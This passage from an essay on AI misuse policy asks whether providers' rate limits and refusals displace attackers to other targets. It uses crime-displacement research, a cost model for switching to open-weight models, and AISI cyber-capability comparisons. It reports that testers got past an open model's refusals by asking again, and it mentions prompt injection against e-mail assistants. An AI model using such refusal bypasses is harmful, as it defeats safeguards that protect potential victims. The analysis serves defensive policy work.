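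The even balance between displacement and diffusion comes from the checks on place. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28 percent and diffusion in 17 percent. An attacker who meets a rate limit is most likely to change method or wait. For those two responses together, the reviewers found displacement in 22 of 80 checks and diffusion in 11. These numbers are small, and they count checks rather than crimes, so a large shift counts the same as a small one.

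Evaluators can also miss displacement when offenders move to another police district or switch to an offence that victims rarely report. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives internet fraud as an example of a harder-to-detect offence.

Physical crime is also a poor guide to automated attacks because moving is harder for a burglar. Offenders prefer places and methods they know, and they are less likely to relocate the farther they would have to go. Learning a new method takes time, and rivals may control the next street. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 study, only 43 percent said they would look for another target after being thwarted. An attacker with a script can try a second provider within seconds and post any new method that works for everyone to use. Attackers can also measure many limits exactly, which removes the uncertainty that helps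 a control's benefits spread.

The comparison fits casual offenders better than committed ones. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing argues that someone who steals the odd item from a local shop won't travel to a distant supermarket when the shop improves its security, but that career criminals and people who steal for money are more likely to move. Someone who tries a jailbreak out of curiosity may well give up at the first obstacle. A fraudster with a quota to fill probably won't, and can often reach another target much more easily than a shoplifter can reach a distant supermarket.

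### When the next option is a downloaded model

For many kinds of misuse, the closest alternative is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

Like any alternative route, it puts a ceiling on the cost a provider can impose, and the more useful the open model is, the lower the ceiling. Suppose help from a provider's model is worth *v* to an attacker and costs *c* to obtain, including all the trouble its limits cause. Help from an open-weight model is worth *w* and costs *d*. The attacker stays with the provider only if *v* − *c* is greater than *w* − *d*, which means that

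*c* < *d* + (*v* − *w*).

If the provider's model is worth $1,000 to an attacker, and an open model is worth $900 and costs $50 to run, the provider can raise the attacker's cost to $150 before the attacker switches to the open model. Stricter limits keep the attacker off the provider's service but don't increase what the attacker pays. If the open model is just as good, the attacker switches once the provider's model costs more than $50 to use.

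AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared the cyberattack skills of open models with those of closed models, which are available only through their developers. It tested them on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones for technically minded beginners to ones for experts, and on simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

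Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research put the gap on offensive cyber tasks at 5.7 months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months for models in general, based on external data.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. An attacker who needs only what GLM-5.2 can do would save money by leaving the closed provider, even if that provider had no limits. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. An attacker who triggers repeated refusals on a closed model could lose the account, but nobody counts refusals on a downloaded model.

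Attackers who needed the newest capabilities had no such substitute in the summer of 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, examined Kimi K3, a stronger model that its Chinese developer, Moonshot, planned to release openly that July. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 turned none of them into an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so with an average of 20. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the best closed models.

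But an average can understate what a patient attacker would get. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. If each run has a one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who makes ten runs has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, without risking an account. The simulation didn't penalise failed runs, but a real victim might notice them.

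So a limit on a closed model mainly protects capabilities that open models don't yet have. If the gap stays at four to seven months, the protection for any one capability lasts about that long, and defenders can use the time to find and repair the flaws the new model exposes. But the gap may change, and AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its measurements also cover only cyber tasks, so they don't show how soon an open model could replace a closed one for someone seeking help with a biological weapon.

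For less demanding misuse, attackers have long been able to switch to another model. Models could write convincing phishing e-mails years before any of those tests, and a fraudster who wants a million of them can use an old open model. A closed provider's rate limit may keep that fraudster off its service, but the victims will still get the e-mails.

Some attacks can't move to a downloaded model because they depend on a particular service. Someone who plants instructions for a company's e-mail assistant wants the mail that assistant can read, which a copy of the model on another computer can't access. Distillers also want answers from the specific model they are copying. These attackers can practise elsewhere, but they have to use the real target to get what they want, and the operator can still count what they do there.
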